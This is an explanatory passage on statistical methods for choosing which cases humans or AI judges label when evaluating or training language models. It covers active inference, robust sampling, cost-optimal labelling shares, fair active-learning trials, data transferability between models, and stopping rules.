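For each of N cases, f is the prediction, y is the rater's answer and π is the chance of selection. L is 1 if a rater labelled the case and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model predicts errors in 30% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones, for a total of 100 errors. Among the 100 labelled hard cases, raters found 40 errors where the model predicted 30. The extra 10 count double, which adds 20 errors to the total. The easy cases need no correction, so the estimate is again 120 errors, or 12%. Poor predictions widen the margin of error but don't bias the estimate.

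Ideally, each case's chance of selection should be proportional to the expected size of its prediction error. But when a model is confident and wrong, the case has a low chance of selection and a large error, which can greatly increase the variance. A case with a prediction error of 0.9 adds 33 times as much to the variance if its chance of selection is 1% than if it is 25%. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in uniform sampling. Weighting the two methods equally, with a budget that covers 20% of the cases, gives every case at least a 10% chance of selection.

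In a test on stored answers to a survey about Joe Biden's political messaging, the method needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain random sample, but only about 25% fewer than a random sample combined with the same predictions. Most of the reduction therefore came from the predictions. If a plain sample took 1,000 answers, adding the predictions would cut that to about 200, and also choosing whom to ask would cut it to about 150.

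In Wang and Li's tests, using a language model's full probabilities instead of its top answer also reduced the error of such corrected estimates, by 3% to 21% across all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Selection can also make an estimate worse. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, showed that poor uncertainty scores can give a noisier result than uniform sampling. Scores based on GPT-4o's stated confidence often caused this, because the model was overconfident and some cases got tiny chances of selection. Their remedy blends the two kinds of sampling:

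chance ∝ (active chance)^(1 − ρ) × (uniform chance)^ρ

With an active chance of 1%, a uniform chance of 16% and ρ at 0.5, the blended chance is 4% before rescaling to fit the budget. An initial set of labels shows how reliable the scores are and therefore how large ρ should be. On survey, census and text data, the blend was almost never worse than active or uniform sampling alone.

A newer method chooses each item to label from the whole remaining pool and updates its predictions after every label. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight datasets using stored answers. Its intervals were reliable on seven. Of those seven, it did worse than plain random sampling on two at every budget, and worse than random sampling with predictions on three. On those three, updating the model after a new label tended to make its predictions worse. Without these updates,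 the method did better than random sampling with predictions on all three.

The eighth dataset had 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the payments, the method's 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for random sampling. The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the method rarely checked them. Samples that missed them gave a low estimate and an interval that was too narrow. A team estimating how often a policy gives a rare dangerous answer faces the same problem.

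When an AI judge supplies the predictions, the team must also decide what share of cases people should label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best fixed share:

share = √[(AI cost / human cost) × E / (V − E)]

V is the variance of the human labels, and E is the judge's average squared error. For evenly divided yes-or-no labels, V is 0.25. If a human label then costs 100 times as much as one from the judge, people should label 5% of the cases when E is 0.05 and 12% when E is 0.15. As E approaches V, the judge becomes useless and people should label every case.

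In a test on Chatbot Arena, varying the share by case cut the budget needed for a given accuracy by about 60%. However, a panel of ten Gemini evaluations stood in for the human, and the settings came from comparisons of other models. On a question-answering task with real human labels, varying the share was hardly better than keeping it fixed. A plain random test set is also easier to reuse, because selection probabilities that suit one question may work badly for the next.

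### A fair trial of selection

To show that selecting labels helps, a trial needs a second arm with the same number of randomly chosen labels. Without that arm, an improvement over the original policy shows only that labels help. In their comparison, Oh and colleagues also kept the prompts, the starting models and the amount of training the same in both arms. Labels used for validation and repeat votes should count towards each arm's budget.

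The team should choose its selection rule before the trial, because picking the best rule afterwards makes active learning look better than it would be in use. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested three common rules on text classification. At least one rule beat random selection in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training size, but the individual rules did so in only 60.9% of their tests.

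Results also vary between runs with different random seeds. If win rates typically vary by 2 points from run to run, detecting a true difference of 3 points takes about seven runs per arm. The team should report every run, since it may not be clear from the average that the policy collapsed in a few of them.

People who gave no training labels should compare the final responses without knowing which arm produced them. Four hundred such comparisons give a margin of error of about 5 points. If an AI judge scores the responses, it should come from a different model family than the AI that labelled the training pairs. In one of Oh and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 models did both jobs, so a policy could have scored higher by learning their quirks. The trial should also check general abilities, because accuracy can fall while the win rate rises.

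Active learning also adds computing and waiting time. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, selection made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Ten labeling rounds of two days each take 20 days, whereas a team that selects at random can order all its labels at once.

For the budget of 3,000, the random arm would take another 2,100 labels, which could be more than selection saves. Lowell and colleagues point out that collecting extra labels for a comparison defeats the purpose of active learning. They also point out that an early lead doesn't reliably predict a later one, so a small pilot may mislead. A practical compromise is to run the full trial on stored human labels from a similar task.

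### Whether selected data suit another model

Labels often stay in use after the model that helped choose them has been replaced. Lowell and colleagues had three older kinds of text classifier select training data for one another. Training on the selected data beat training on random data in only 37.5% of the reported results. In one case, a classifier labeled 73.6% of customer reviews correctly after training on random data, but 71.1% after training on data that another kind of classifier had chosen. Selected data helped more consistently for finding names of people and places in text.

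Later tests used pre-trained language models. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that BERT and ELECTRA, two models of similar size, could not replace each other when choosing data for the name-finding task. This needn't conflict with the earlier result, since data chosen by a different model can be worse than data a model chooses for itself and still be better than randomly chosen data.

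Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, ran a larger comparison with BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. They used three selection rules on four text-classification datasets, drew up to 1,500 stored labels, 50 at a time, and repeated each setting with 20 different starting sets. The table counts the settings in which selected data did better or worse than randomly chosen data over the whole course of training.

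| Who used the data | Part of training | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose them | All | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| The model that chose them | After the first 500 labels | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| A different model | All | 40 | 15 | 17 |
| A different model | After the first 500 labels | 56 | 11 | 5 |

Reusing the selected data to train another model was riskier, especially with small datasets. Selecting by entropy alone helped the second model in 10 of 24 settings and hurt it in 11, while BADGE, which combines uncertainty with variety, helped in 20 and hurt in 2. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that different models find roughly the same cases difficult overall. Entropy selects those cases one cluster at a time, in an order that depends on the model, while BADGE samples from all of them at once.

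These tasks have right answers and the models are small by current standards, so the counts may not carry over to preference pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* is somewhat encouraging because other models learned from pairs chosen by an ensemble of small networks. But all of those models started from Tulu 3, so the study doesn't show whether the pairs would suit a different model family. A team that expects to change models should use a selection rule with a variety term, mix in some random cases, and store every vote with the rater's identity and the case's chance of selection.

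### When to stop collecting

The most direct sign that labeling can stop is a flat learning curve on the random test set. With 300 test cases, a one-point gain from a single round can't be distinguished from noise, so it is better to compare accuracy each time the number of labels doubles. If going from 750 to 1,500 labels raised accuracy from 70% to 72%, another two points would probably take at least 1,500 more labels. At $2 per label, the team can decide whether two points are worth at least $3,000.

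A curve can also flatten because the model is too small. If a larger model trained on the same labels does better, new labels weren't the most urgent need. The overall curve can also flatten while one topic is still improving, so important topics need their own test cases. Falling uncertainty alone is a poor reason to stop labeling, because the members of an ensemble can agree on a mistake.

The team can also stop selecting by uncertainty when further raters agree with each other only about half the time on the disputed cases. At that point, the selection rule is mostly finding near-ties rather than gaps that more labels could fill. The team may still collect random cases or move to new topics.

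When a team compares two finished models, it can use the width of the confidence interval to decide when to stop collecting labels. If the new model wins 54% of comparisons, give or take 3 points, the team can stop. But it shouldn't check an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stop as soon as the interval excludes 50%. With five evenly spaced checks, it would declare a winner between two equally good models about 14% of the time. The team can instead fix the number of labels in advance or use intervals that allow for repeated checks, which Zrnic and Candès provide for some of their estimates.
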